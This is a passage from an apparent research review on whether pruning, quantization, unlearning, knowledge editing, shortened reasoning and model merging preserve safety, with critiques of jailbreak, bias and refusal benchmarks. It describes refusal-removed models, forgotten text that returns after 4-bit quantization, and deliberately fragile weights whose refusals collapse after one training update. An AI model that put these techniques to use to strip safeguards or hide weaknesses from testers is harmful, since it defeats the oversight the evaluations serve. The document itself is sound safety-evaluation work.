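Some evaluations do include harmless requests but then combine them with harmful ones in a single score. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compare pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Their safety score averages three ratios between the compressed model and the original: resistance to jailbreaks, performance on XSTest, and refusal of openly malicious requests, or "misuse". Higher counts as better on all three. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

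| Build | Jailbreaks | XSTest | Misuse | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.97 | 57.00 | 86.97 | 100 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 90.97 | 65.00 | 68.31 | 99.06 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 37.00 | 62.00 | 88.67 | 84.42 |
| Minitron-Depth | 87.90 | 66.50 | 35.95 | 86.36 |

The SparseGPT build, which has two of every four neighboring weights set to zero, seems to have kept 99% of its safety:

100 × (90.97/86.97 + 65.00/57.00 + 68.31/86.97) / 3 = 99.06

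Yet its refusal of misuse fell by almost 19 points, and improvements on the other two tests hid the loss. The XSTest result is a particular problem because a model that becomes less willing to refuse any request will tend to improve on XSTest while it gets worse on misuse. The composite therefore partly cancels the kind of change that a safety test should detect.

Models with similar composite scores can also fail in very different ways. The GPTQ build still refused openly malicious requests but lost most of its resistance to jailbreaks. Minitron-Depth, a distilled model with half the layers, did the reverse. Their scores differ by less than two points, but a developer would need to respond to the two failures differently.

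Von Rad and colleagues used the same average score for one of their main findings, that retained performance and retained safety were almost uncorrelated (−0.04) across 17 compressed models. This is a good reason not to infer one from the other, but it doesn't show that jailbreak resistance, over-refusal and misuse refusal are each unrelated to performance, because opposite relationships could cancel in the average.

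The individual scores may also be unreliable. In a human check of 13 jailbreak replies, the automated judge was right about only eight. Some values also recur in unlikely places. Three pruned Llama builds have a jailbreak score of 90.97, and the original Qwen model has the same number as its misuse score, which may indicate a copying error. The arithmetic problem with the composite would remain even if some of these values were wrong.

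### When lost capability looks like safety

A damaged model may give fewer harmful answers only because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and 90 of 100 harmless ones, and refuses the rest. Pruning leaves its refusals unchanged but turns half of its answers into nonsense. If the judge doesn't count nonsense as a harmful answer, the attack success rate falls from 20% to 10%, while over-refusal stays at 10%. By these two measures the pruned model looks safer and no less useful, but it now gives useful answers to only 45 of the harmless requests, down from 90.

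A test with harmless requests has to count refusals and also have a judge check whether the other replies answer the question. Choudhary and colleagues, for instance, report "benign compliance" as the share of replies that are not refusals, so an irrelevant reply would count as compliance.

The SparseGPT build may be an example of lost capability that looks like safety. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76.8% to 9.3%, while its measured resistance to jailbreaks rose by four points. Some of those jailbreaks ask for the answer in Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. A model that can no longer write in this style could fail to give a harmful answer without recognising that the request was harmful. Von Rad and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and their judge also made mistakes on Leetspeak replies, so the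 cause of the increase is uncertain.

Lost capability is less likely to explain the extra caution in Kaya's 4-bit Llama. Of the three models, it lost the least accuracy in predicting ordinary replies, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell the most. However, Kaya did not run a task benchmark, so the model may have lost a narrower ability, such as following the long, complicated instructions that many jailbreaks contain.

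## Harms that refusal tests do not cover

Testing a model on both harmful and harmless requests shows whether it refuses the right things, but many failures don't involve refusal. A model can repeat private text, treat a false document as true or produce a stereotype in reply to an ordinary question. To find out whether an intervention preserved safety more broadly, researchers need held-out tests. "Held-out" can describe either the harm or the prompts. A held-out harm is a kind of harm that the method's designers did not work on, such as bias for a method meant to preserve refusal. Held-out prompts are ones that nobody used to tune the method, even if they cover the same kind of harm.

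### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model forget part of its training data, such as copyrighted books or personal details. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen that data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of quantizing such a model. They used MUSE, a benchmark with two collections of text to forget: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels.

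The two basic methods tested were gradient ascent (GA), which reverses ordinary training so that the model becomes less likely to produce the text it should forget, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats that text as a bad answer. Because either method can ruin a model, researchers usually add a constraint. One option, GDR, keeps training the model on data it should remember. The other, KLR, penalises the model when its predictions on that data differ from the original model's.

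With a constraint, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The table gives results for the novels. Recall measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and utility measures the model's knowledge of related material that it should keep. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Recall, full precision | Recall, 8-bit | Recall, 4-bit | Utility, full precision | Utility, 4-bit |
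|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| GA, no constraint | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA with GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| GA with KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO with GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO with KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

GA without a constraint seems to survive quantization, but only because it removed all of the model's knowledge. For three of the four constrained methods, utility rose at 4 bits, so a developer who checked only capability would have seen an improvement. A refusal test would not have helped either, because asking a model to continue a passage from a novel is not an openly harmful request. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as simple rounding.

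The failure is large whether the baseline is the 4-bit original or the full-precision one, but the 83% needs some care because the 4-bit original also recalls less. For GA with KLR, Zhang and colleagues report that about 89% of the knowledge came back (75.6/85.3). Measured against the full-precision original, it would be 76%. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase from 13% to 54% on the news articles, which matches a comparison with the full-precision original.

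MUSE also includes a privacy test, in which an attacker tries to tell the forgotten articles from articles the model never saw. A score of 0 means the attack works no better than on a model trained without the forgotten articles. On the news collection, the original model scored −99.8. The model unlearned using GA with GDR scored 87.1 at full precision, also far from 0, and −99.1 at 4 bits. After quantization, the attacker could identify the "forgotten" articles almost as well as before the unlearning.

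### How rounding removes a small update

Unlearning methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight in a group is 200, so weights round to multiples of 25 at 4 bits and of about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves another weight from 30 to 35. At 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 34.4, so most of the change remains.

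A change smaller than the quantization step can still alter a weight's rounded value if the weight is near a rounding boundary. The chance of this is roughly the size of the change divided by the step. Mishra and Mehreen (*QUAIL*, 2026) measured an average weight change of 0.00003 in a 7-billion-parameter model after unlearning. With their 4-bit step of 0.268, about one weight in 9,000 should round to a different value. They found that at least 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same values as in the original model.

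The explanation is probably right, but these measurements don't fully support it. At 8 bits, about 99% of the weights also matched those of the original model, but Zhang and colleagues found that the text stayed forgotten at 8 bits. One likely reason is that Mishra and Mehreen used a single range of values for a whole matrix or model. Common quantizers set a separate scale for each small group of weights, which makes the steps smaller and preserves more of the update. Another possible reason is that changes to 1% of the weights are enough to keep the text forgotten.

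### Repairs for unlearning

Zhang and colleagues proposed the first repair, SURE, which makes larger changes but only in the parts of the model most relevant to the text. On the novels, it reduced 4-bit recall for GA with KLR from 75.6 to 16.4. For GA with GDR, it reduced recall from 17.9 to 0.0 and raised MUSE's utility score at full precision. But it cut accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is not part of MUSE, from 35.1% to 0.2%.

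Wang and colleagues instead round the most sensitive weights during the unlearning itself, so that training favours changes that survive rounding. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. These are their recall scores on the news articles:

| Unlearning method | Full precision | 4-bit | 4-bit with SURE | 4-bit with the new repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with GDR | 0.0 | 25.0 | 21.2 | 21.1 |
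| GA with KLR | 14.1 | 33.8 | 19.3 | 22.2 |
| NPO with GDR | 0.3 | 33.2 | 21.1 | 21.8 |
| NPO with KLR | 16.6 | 34.1 | 19.1 | 22.9 |

Recall stayed above the full-precision level in all four cases, so the new repair did not preserve the original result. A fairer comparison is with the model that never trained on the articles, which scored 18.5 at 4 bits because some phrases in a news story are easy to guess. The repaired models came within about 5 points of that score. The larger loss was in utility, which was between 32 and 39, compared with 46.5 for the model that never trained on the articles. SURE left slightly less recall in three of the four cases, but the new repair kept more utility in all of them. Wang and colleagues also tested two of the methods with AWQ and GPTQ, and recall was between 21.2 and 26.0.

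*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports better forgetting scores on the same benchmark. After quantization to 4 bits, recall of the news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and knowledge of their content from 19.4 to 28.8, but both remained below the scores of a model not trained on the articles. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) puts the unlearning into a LoRA adapter and merges it into the model before quantization. This made forgetting more robust to 4-bit quantization than updating all the weights did.

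QUAIL is less convincing. During unlearning, it penalises the model if its raw output scores on the forgotten text stay too close to the original model's. Mishra and Mehreen argue that a large enough difference in the outputs forces weight changes large enough to survive rounding. This does not follow, since thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large difference in the output. The results on the news articles also don't support the abstract's claim that QUAIL preserves forgetting at 4 bits. Recall at 4 bits was 24.4 without the penalty. With it, one of the ten settings scored 24.2 and the other nine scored between 24.8 and 37.0.

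### Editing and the ability to judge evidence

A model that looks things up can base its answer on a retrieved document or on what it learned in training. The standard editing tests check only the answers, so they do not measure how the model chooses between them. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested it on 174 facts about subjects that the edits never mentioned.

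For each question q and document c, Anand compared the model's remembered answer with a competing one:

M = log P(competing answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

The model is confident in its answer when M is far from zero in either direction. An intact model tends to be right when it is confident, so a developer could let it answer the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. To measure how well confidence predicts accuracy, Anand ranked the decisions by confidence and calculated the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The area under the resulting curve, AURC, increases when confidence predicts accuracy less well.

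| Model | MMLU | Perplexity | Increase in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random change of equal size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA edits | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT edits | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Severe random change | 37.25% | 25.97 | 0.088 |

The cautious LoRA version matched the unedited model's MMLU score exactly, but its AURC rose about twenty times as much as under a random change of equal size. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Anand chose the LoRA settings using only edit success and the stability of unrelated answers, so the test of evidence was held out in both senses.

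The LoRA change left the model's MMLU score unchanged but almost tripled its perplexity, so the model was damaged in other ways. The severe random change raised perplexity by nearly as much and AURC by about four fifths as much, although it also ruined the MMLU score. General damage might therefore explain part of the LoRA result. MEMIT, which uses a formula to calculate the weight changes for a batch of edits, provides stronger evidence of a specific loss, because it barely raised perplexity but still did more harm than the severe random change.

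In a more realistic test, the models answered questions using retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT. Every question came with three documents, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use. On Mistral-7B, the increase in AURC ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 when only the order of the same 1,000 edits changed. The direction of the effect is well supported, but a single run is weak evidence of its size.

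The standard editing tests also missed much cruder damage. In three of the five combinations of model and editing method, including AlphaEdit on Qwen, MMLU scores fell to about the level of guessing, but the tests still counted every edit as a success.

### Shorter reasoning

Before answering, reasoning models write a chain of thought that is often thousands of tokens long, and several methods shorten it to save money. Researchers usually judge these methods by accuracy and tokens saved. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added four other tests. HarmBench was scored in this paper by the share of safe replies. AgentHarm measures how often a model with access to tools completes a harmful task. FaithEval tests whether a model indicates that the supplied text doesn't answer a question, and MMLU-ProX tests knowledge in 29 languages.

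L1 and Thinkless retrain the model with reinforcement learning, TokenSkip removes tokens from the reasoning, and BeConcise only adds "Be concise." to the system prompt. The table shows changes from each original model in percentage points. Higher scores are better on every measure except AgentHarm, where they are worse.

| Model and method | HarmBench | AgentHarm | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
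| Qwen3-8B, L1-Exact | −10.0 | +6.2 | +3.2 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BeConcise | −5.8 | −3.5 | −2.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, TokenSkip | −3.5 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −5.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1-Exact | −1.2 | – | −16.4 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Thinkless | −3.0 | – | −16.8 | −0.8 |

Qwen3-8B with L1 did worse on ordinary harmful requests but better on the tests of honesty and languages. The two small models' HarmBench scores barely changed, but the models became much more likely to invent an answer. The scores may have changed little partly because the original models gave safe replies to only about a fifth of the harmful requests, which left little room for a drop. A developer could not have predicted the other results from any one test.

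The AgentHarm results are less certain than the HarmBench ones. AgentHarm has 176 tasks, but they consist of 44 basic tasks with four variants each. Even if all 176 were independent, the 90% interval would be about ±5.5 points if 20% of them changed outcome. L1's increase is barely outside that range and BeConcise's decrease is well within it, so the data don't establish that BeConcise makes agents safer.

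It is also unclear whether shorter reasoning causes the losses. With BeConcise, Qwen3-8B's average output on HarmBench grew from 682 to 880 tokens, and Thinkless also lengthened its model's output on that test. In those cases, the new instruction or the retraining is a more likely cause than lost reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues also propose an efficiency score for each test, with 1 as the break-even point:

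E = (new score / original score)² × √(original length / new length)

For a pruned version of QwQ-32B-Preview, the share of safe replies on HarmBench fell from 64.2% to 54.2% while the average length halved, which gives E = 1.02. The formula counts a 10-point loss of safety as a slight net benefit. That may be a reasonable trade for accuracy in some products, but a claim that safety was retained should not cite the score without the two safety rates.

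### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests of bias can miss stereotypes that a model produces in open-ended answers. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended tests on Qwen3.6-27B at several levels of compression. The open-ended questions covered eight languages, including Arabic and Spanish. Claude Sonnet 5, as an independent judge, labelled whether each answer endorsed a stereotype.

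| Measure | 16-bit | "4-bit" | "2-bit" | "1-bit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Unbiased answers, multiple choice | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Stereotypes in open-ended answers | not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Files often hold more bits per weight than their labels indicate, so Ferrara measured the actual averages. The "4-bit" file averages 5.2 bits and the "2-bit" file averages 2.8.

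About a quarter of the model's open-ended answers contained a stereotype, although it did almost perfectly on refusal and multiple-choice questions. This is good evidence that the usual checks can miss stereotypes. But the result is not evidence that quantization caused them, because there is no 16-bit score for the open-ended questions and the rate is roughly flat from "4-bit" to "1-bit". The paper's abstract still calls increased bias the principal side effect of quantization. Scores from a second judge, which belongs to the same model family as the model under test, rose steadily from 4.2% to 7.8%. That rise deserves little weight, because the judge's labels were unrelated to those of two independent judges in a smaller comparison. Ferrara also treats the rise as provisional.

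CEB, another open-ended test, gives better evidence of an increase. It shares no questions with the first test, and the independent judge's rate rose from 13.5% at "4-bit" to 23.0% at "2-bit", with about 960 answers at each level. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but it concerns compression well beyond 4 bits and does not show whether the rate changes between 16 bits and 4.

Changes in bias can also cancel out in an average. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) calculated how often a model prefers the stereotypical answer before and after compression. After compression with one 3-bit method, Llama-3.1-8B's preference for stereotypes rose by about 6 points on questions about men and fell by about 4 on questions about women, so the overall score hardly changed.

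Their most extreme results are less reliable. After pruning, the same model's preference for stereotypes about secretaries fell by 53 points, with a 95% interval from 14 to 78. Qwen-3-8B's preference for stereotypes about Down's syndrome rose by 38 points, but the interval includes zero. These are also the largest changes among many small groups, so they are more useful for deciding what to retest than as measurements.

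Wu and colleagues found that mild compression turned 22% to 35% of models' correct answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, into wrong ones. The models' median confidence in these new errors was still between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user would often get no warning.

*Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026), unlike some other studies, found no increase in stereotyping when it tested for one with an analysis planned in advance. In the only significant result, a 4-bit 32B model went along with weak stereotypes about countries 4.4 points less often. An 8B model's answers became less varied, but the changes were not consistently stereotypical. For example, it named Toyota more often and Honda less. Taken together, the studies support testing a build for bias, but not a general rule that quantization makes models more biased.

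### Prompts that helped to tune the method

The second sense of "held-out" matters even when a paper tests only one kind of harm. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a defense on the same 400 prompts, and every setting has a true rate of 10% unsafe replies. Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 7.2% on average. Reporting that figure would understate the true rate by almost 3 points, entirely because of luck. In practice, the errors are correlated because the settings share the same prompts, so the bias would be smaller.

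Djuhera and colleagues, who used DirectHarm results to choose some of SafeMERGE's settings, describe tuning on the test prompts as standard practice in this field. They also ran a check in which they chose the settings on some prompts and measured the result on others. This is the right way to guard against settings that score well by chance, and it takes little extra work because the prompts already exist. Methods papers should report the result from this kind of split as their main result.

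Testing a method on a separate split of the same prompt collection can't show whether it works on a different kind of prompt. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports a fine-tuned model that looked safer than its original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. A paper that used only one of these sets could have reported either conclusion, depending on which set it used.

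The two sets differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts for each of 44 narrow categories of risk. BeaverTails-Intent has 500 prompts that GPT-4o classified as clearly harmful in intent, taken from a larger collection that also includes innocent and ambiguous ones. If fine-tuning makes a model more careful about borderline advice but less careful about openly malicious requests, the model will score better on a set with more borderline prompts and worse on a set of malicious ones. GPT-4o's labels are also imperfect, since the researchers agreed with only 78 of the 100 they checked.

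### Choosing which harms to test

Nobody can test every harm, and a few tests of adequate size are more useful than many small ones because each added test makes it harder for a good build to pass. Suppose a developer runs ten independent equivalence tests, each with enough prompts to give an unchanged build an 80% chance of passing. The build would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 620 prompts per test instead of 343, assuming 10% churn and a 5-point margin.

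The intervention is the best guide to what could go wrong. If a developer has made a model forget something, the first test after quantization should check whether the model remembers it again. Editing changes how a model uses facts, so an edited model that will search for documents should be tested with misleading ones. For shortened reasoning, the results above suggest testing for invented answers and testing on harmful agent tasks. These choices assume a mechanism that may be wrong, so it is worth adding at least one test whose result the method's designers had no reason to expect to change.

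The choice of which harms to test for should depend on how the model will be used and how severe each harm is. A company that uses a model to screen job applications has more reason to test for bias than one that uses it to write code, which has more reason to test for harmful use of tools. A rare failure that could help someone make a weapon may be worth testing for before a common one that causes mild offence, although rare failures take more prompts to detect.

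The studies discussed here provide developers with little evidence about some serious harms. The agent results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and 44 basic tasks. The privacy results concern text that someone had tried to remove from a model, so they can't show whether quantizing or merging an ordinary model makes it reveal more personal data. Quantization alone may reduce this risk, since the original MUSE models recalled less of their training text at 4 bits. None of these studies tested for broad misalignment, such as a model becoming deceptive or hostile in situations unrelated to the change. A paper that tested only refusal can claim that its method preserved refusal, but it provides no evidence about whether the method preserved agent safety, privacy or general conduct.

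## Evidence from model internals and mathematical guarantees

Behavioral tests need many prompts and reliable labels, and they never cover every harm. Inspecting a model's weights or activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) would be more convenient, as would proving that an intervention does not change the model's behavior. An internal check could replace behavioral tests only if modified models that pass it also stay safe, so a single model that passes but stops refusing harmful requests rules it out. A proof would have to cover the requests that matter. Lossless compression meets that standard because the computer recovers the original weights exactly before running the model. None of the interventions in this literature preserves the model exactly, so their guarantees are narrower.

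### What AlphaEdit guarantees

To protect stored facts, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the facts' subject vectors, called keys, in a matrix K₀, usually estimated from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. When an edit calls for a change Δ to a weight matrix W, a projection matrix P removes the part of Δ that would affect those keys. The guarantee is

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's output for every sampled fact stays the same. It also stays the same for any key that is a weighted sum of sampled keys.

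Suppose each key has three numbers and the sample contains the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An edit can then change only the weight on the third number. To raise the output for a key of (0.6, 0, 0.8) by 4, the editor adds (0, 0, 5) to the weights, since 5 × 0.8 = 4.

| Input | Key | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled fact A | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Sampled fact B | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Edited fact | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | +4 |
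| Harmful request outside the sample | (0.5, 0.7, 0.5) | +2.5 |

The guarantee holds exactly, but the output for the harmful request changes more than half as much as the output for the edited fact. Whether the model still refuses depends on how later layers process that change. An editor could add harmful requests to the sample, much as SaLoRA does for adapters, but each new key can further restrict the possible edits and protects only similar keys.

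In practice, the guarantee is approximate even for the sampled facts. The sample has far more keys than each key has numbers, so it probably leaves few or no directions completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore also allow edits in directions that the sample barely uses.

The projection did not fully preserve the model's knowledge outside the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, specificity, which measures whether the model keeps its answers about closely related subjects, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. That was still the best result among the eight editing methods the paper compared, so the projection seems useful.

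### The reproduction at 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. They describe performance as stable up to about 3,000 edits and worse after about 5,000. The table shows the share of edits for which the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
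| Llama3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |

A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may use up the free directions, which would explain the drop but not GPT-J's recovery. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. The results are good evidence that the protection has a limit, but they only weakly support placing it near 5,000 edits.

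They also ran XSTest, scoring whether each model answered the safe prompts and refused the unsafe ones. Llama3-8B started with the highest score and held it until about 5,000 edits, then fell sharply to the level of the other three models, whose scores stayed roughly flat. Two of those three, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, never had refusal training, so there was little refusal behavior for the edits to remove.

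The evidence of a safety loss comes from one model, and a combined score can't show whether that model refused too little or too much. General damage to the model is a likely cause, since its accuracy on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or the published code caused this.

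### The refusal direction after quantization

A chat model's activations tend to differ in a consistent way between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Researchers summarize this difference as a refusal direction. The further a prompt moves the activations along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. If quantization weakened refusal by distorting the direction, comparing it before and after quantization could reveal the damage without any labeled replies.

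Kadadekar made that comparison for the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. It stayed above 0.97 (an angle of at most 14 degrees) in every build, including the one whose refusal rate fell by 68 points. The similarity did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others.

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even if its refusal direction doesn't change. Suppose a model refuses when its state reaches 3 along that direction, and harmful requests usually bring it to 5. If compression reduces the 5 to 2, the model stops refusing, but the similarity between the directions before and after compression is still 1. Kadadekar suggests measuring the strength of the signal as a next step.

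Another possible explanation is that part of the measured loss came from the difference in software between these builds and their baselines, which would not be expected to change the refusal direction.

Kadadekar also looked at individual neurons, selecting the 5% in each tested layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, but the ratio was not specific to the dangerous builds, so it couldn't be used to identify them. The selected neurons may have larger rounding errors simply because their weights are larger. Comparing them with neurons of similar weight size would test this.

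Kaya measured how far each build's state moved along the original model's refusal direction, just before the build began generating text. In the table, negative values mean movement away from refusal, which should go with more compliance. Changes in compliance are in percentage points.

| Build and test | Movement along refusal direction | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, forced start | −0.80 | +6.2 |
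| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, free start | −1.42 | −2.3 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4, forced start | −0.61 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, free start | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, forced start | +0.11 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, twice the rounding error, free start | −0.33 | −17.8 |

The two significant 4-bit shifts fit the prediction, but some other results didn't, so the measure can't replace a behavioral test. Qwen's state moved furthest from refusal in the test where its behavior did not change significantly. The Llama build with doubled error became much less compliant, but its state moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Across all builds, the correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen, which could be chance, and −0.54 for Llama, which was barely significant.

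One possible reason is that an average movement matters only if many prompts were already close to the point where the model switches between refusing and complying. Kaya's analysis is correlational, so it can't confirm this.

### A geometric check before merging

Ma and colleagues looked for a warning sign in a model's weights that could be measured before anyone merges or attacks the model. They compared each aligned base model with a public copy with its refusals removed. The main directions of the difference form what they call a safety subspace. For any task vector, they calculated the overlap, the share of the vector's squared length that lies in that subspace. If the subspace were the first axis, a task vector of (3, 4) would have an overlap of 9/25, or 0.36.

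The overlap was about 0.99 for the refusal-removed models and 0.001 for the mathematics skill. The first figure is close to circular, since the same models defined the subspace. A coding skill that was not used to build the subspace provided a better test. The coding skill's overlap was also about 0.001, and merging it into Qwen barely raised the attack success rate, from 20% to 24% on plain requests and from 48% to 50% under GCG. Skills for medicine, finance and law had equally low overlaps.

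But a low overlap does not show that a merge is safe:

| Model merged into Qwen | Overlap | ASR on plain requests (20% before merging) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-removed copy used to build the subspace | 0.99 | 46% |
| Coding skill | 0.001 | 24% |
| General instruction-following | 0.034 | 28% |
| Copy trained to answer harmful requests | 0.001 | 47% |

The last model did as much damage as the first, although its overlap was as low as the coding skill's. A different kind of training had removed its refusals, and that training changed the weights in other directions. Low overlap is therefore not enough to show that a merge is safe to release.

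The instruction-following model is harder to interpret. Its overlap of 0.034 may be well above chance, since a random update to a matrix with 4,096 outputs would have an average overlap of about 0.002 with eight directions. A lower cut-off might flag such models, but the study has too few cases to choose one. Ma and colleagues also tried to predict how much each merge would increase vulnerability to attack, but their predictions were no better than chance. They acknowledge that testing the donor model directly is more sensitive than measuring its overlap.

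### Reading whether a model recognizes danger

*Silent Alarm*, published in July 2026, describes a protocol for measuring danger recognition before a model writes anything. A tool called the Jacobian lens estimates which words each layer's internal state makes available for later output. The protocol works as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt, and the lens lists the 100 highest-ranked tokens at each layer.
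2. A program counts how many come from a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality, and adds the counts across layers.
3. The recognition score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one.

A score of 0.5 means the counts do not distinguish the two groups, and a score of 1 means they separate them perfectly. The dangerous prompts were the 313 in StrongREJECT. The 320 harmless prompts came from XSTest and a similar set and also contain alarming words, so such words alone should not produce a high score. The protocol needs one pass through the model per prompt and no judge.

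The researchers checked the scores against the share of replies that StrongREJECT's grader rated harmful. They also included one version of Qwen3-4B with its refusals removed and another with extra safety training, to test whether the scores detected a known change in each direction.

| Model | Recognition score | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusals removed | 0.593 | 90.4% |
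| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 0.854 | 18.8% |

The score clearly detected the removal of refusals but did not detect the extra safety training, perhaps because the original model already scored close to 1. The measured harm rate for the model with extra safety training may also be too high. Its replies typically said that the request was illegal and offered an alternative, and the paper suggests that the grader misclassified some of these longer replies as harmful help. Without human labels, it is unclear how much of the gap between recognition and behavior is real.

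The 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B lost some recognition, but its harm rate did not rise. The paper presents such a drop as an early sign of degradation. It could also be a false alarm, and the study has no jailbreak results to show whether the build became easier to attack. The paper also states that passing the check does not certify that a build is safe, and that the build still needs behavioral tests.

### What tests of the original can certify

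Each of these internal measures has failed to predict some change in behavior, but behavioral tests also have limits. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a model's outputs, cannot certify that a model will stay aligned after further training, even with unlimited queries.

The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Take a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. One version has weights 1 and 1, and another has 0.1 and 10, so both return the input unchanged. Now train each for one step on an example where the input is 1 and the target is 2, with squared error and a step size of 0.01:

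| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Version B | 0.1, 10 | 1 | 0.2, 10.001 | 2.00 |

No test of outputs before training could distinguish the two versions. A larger network has many more ways to divide a function between two layers. Bakman and colleagues show that, with one of these divisions, a single training step makes the model produce a chosen forbidden output, even on harmless data.

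The theorem assumes that only the last two layers change, that both are linear, and that the model takes one training step with squared error. It also assumes that the training data produce some error and that the forbidden input has some relation to those data in the model's internal representation. The researchers expect the argument to extend to other error measures.

The result also shows that weights with this hidden weakness can exist, but Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces them. In their experiments, they deliberately made language models fragile. A fragile Llama-3.2-3B gave safe replies to 95.4% of AdvBench requests before the update, and to 8.5% after one update on 32 ordinary instructions. The normal version barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.3%. When the update used mathematics problems instead, the fragile model still gave safe replies to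 92.3%.

In a short abstract of the same work, Bakman and colleagues state that the failure persists across step sizes and hundreds of updates. The full paper makes a weaker claim about step size, because the failure did not appear at the smallest of the three sizes tested.

The theorem matters for a retention claim when the tests come before the intervention. A developer who tests a chat model and then fine-tunes it cannot assume that the results still apply, however thorough the tests were. If the developer tests the fine-tuned model instead, a prompt can reveal any forbidden behavior that the update activated. Those tests may still be too small or too easy, but the theorem doesn't apply again unless someone trains the model further.

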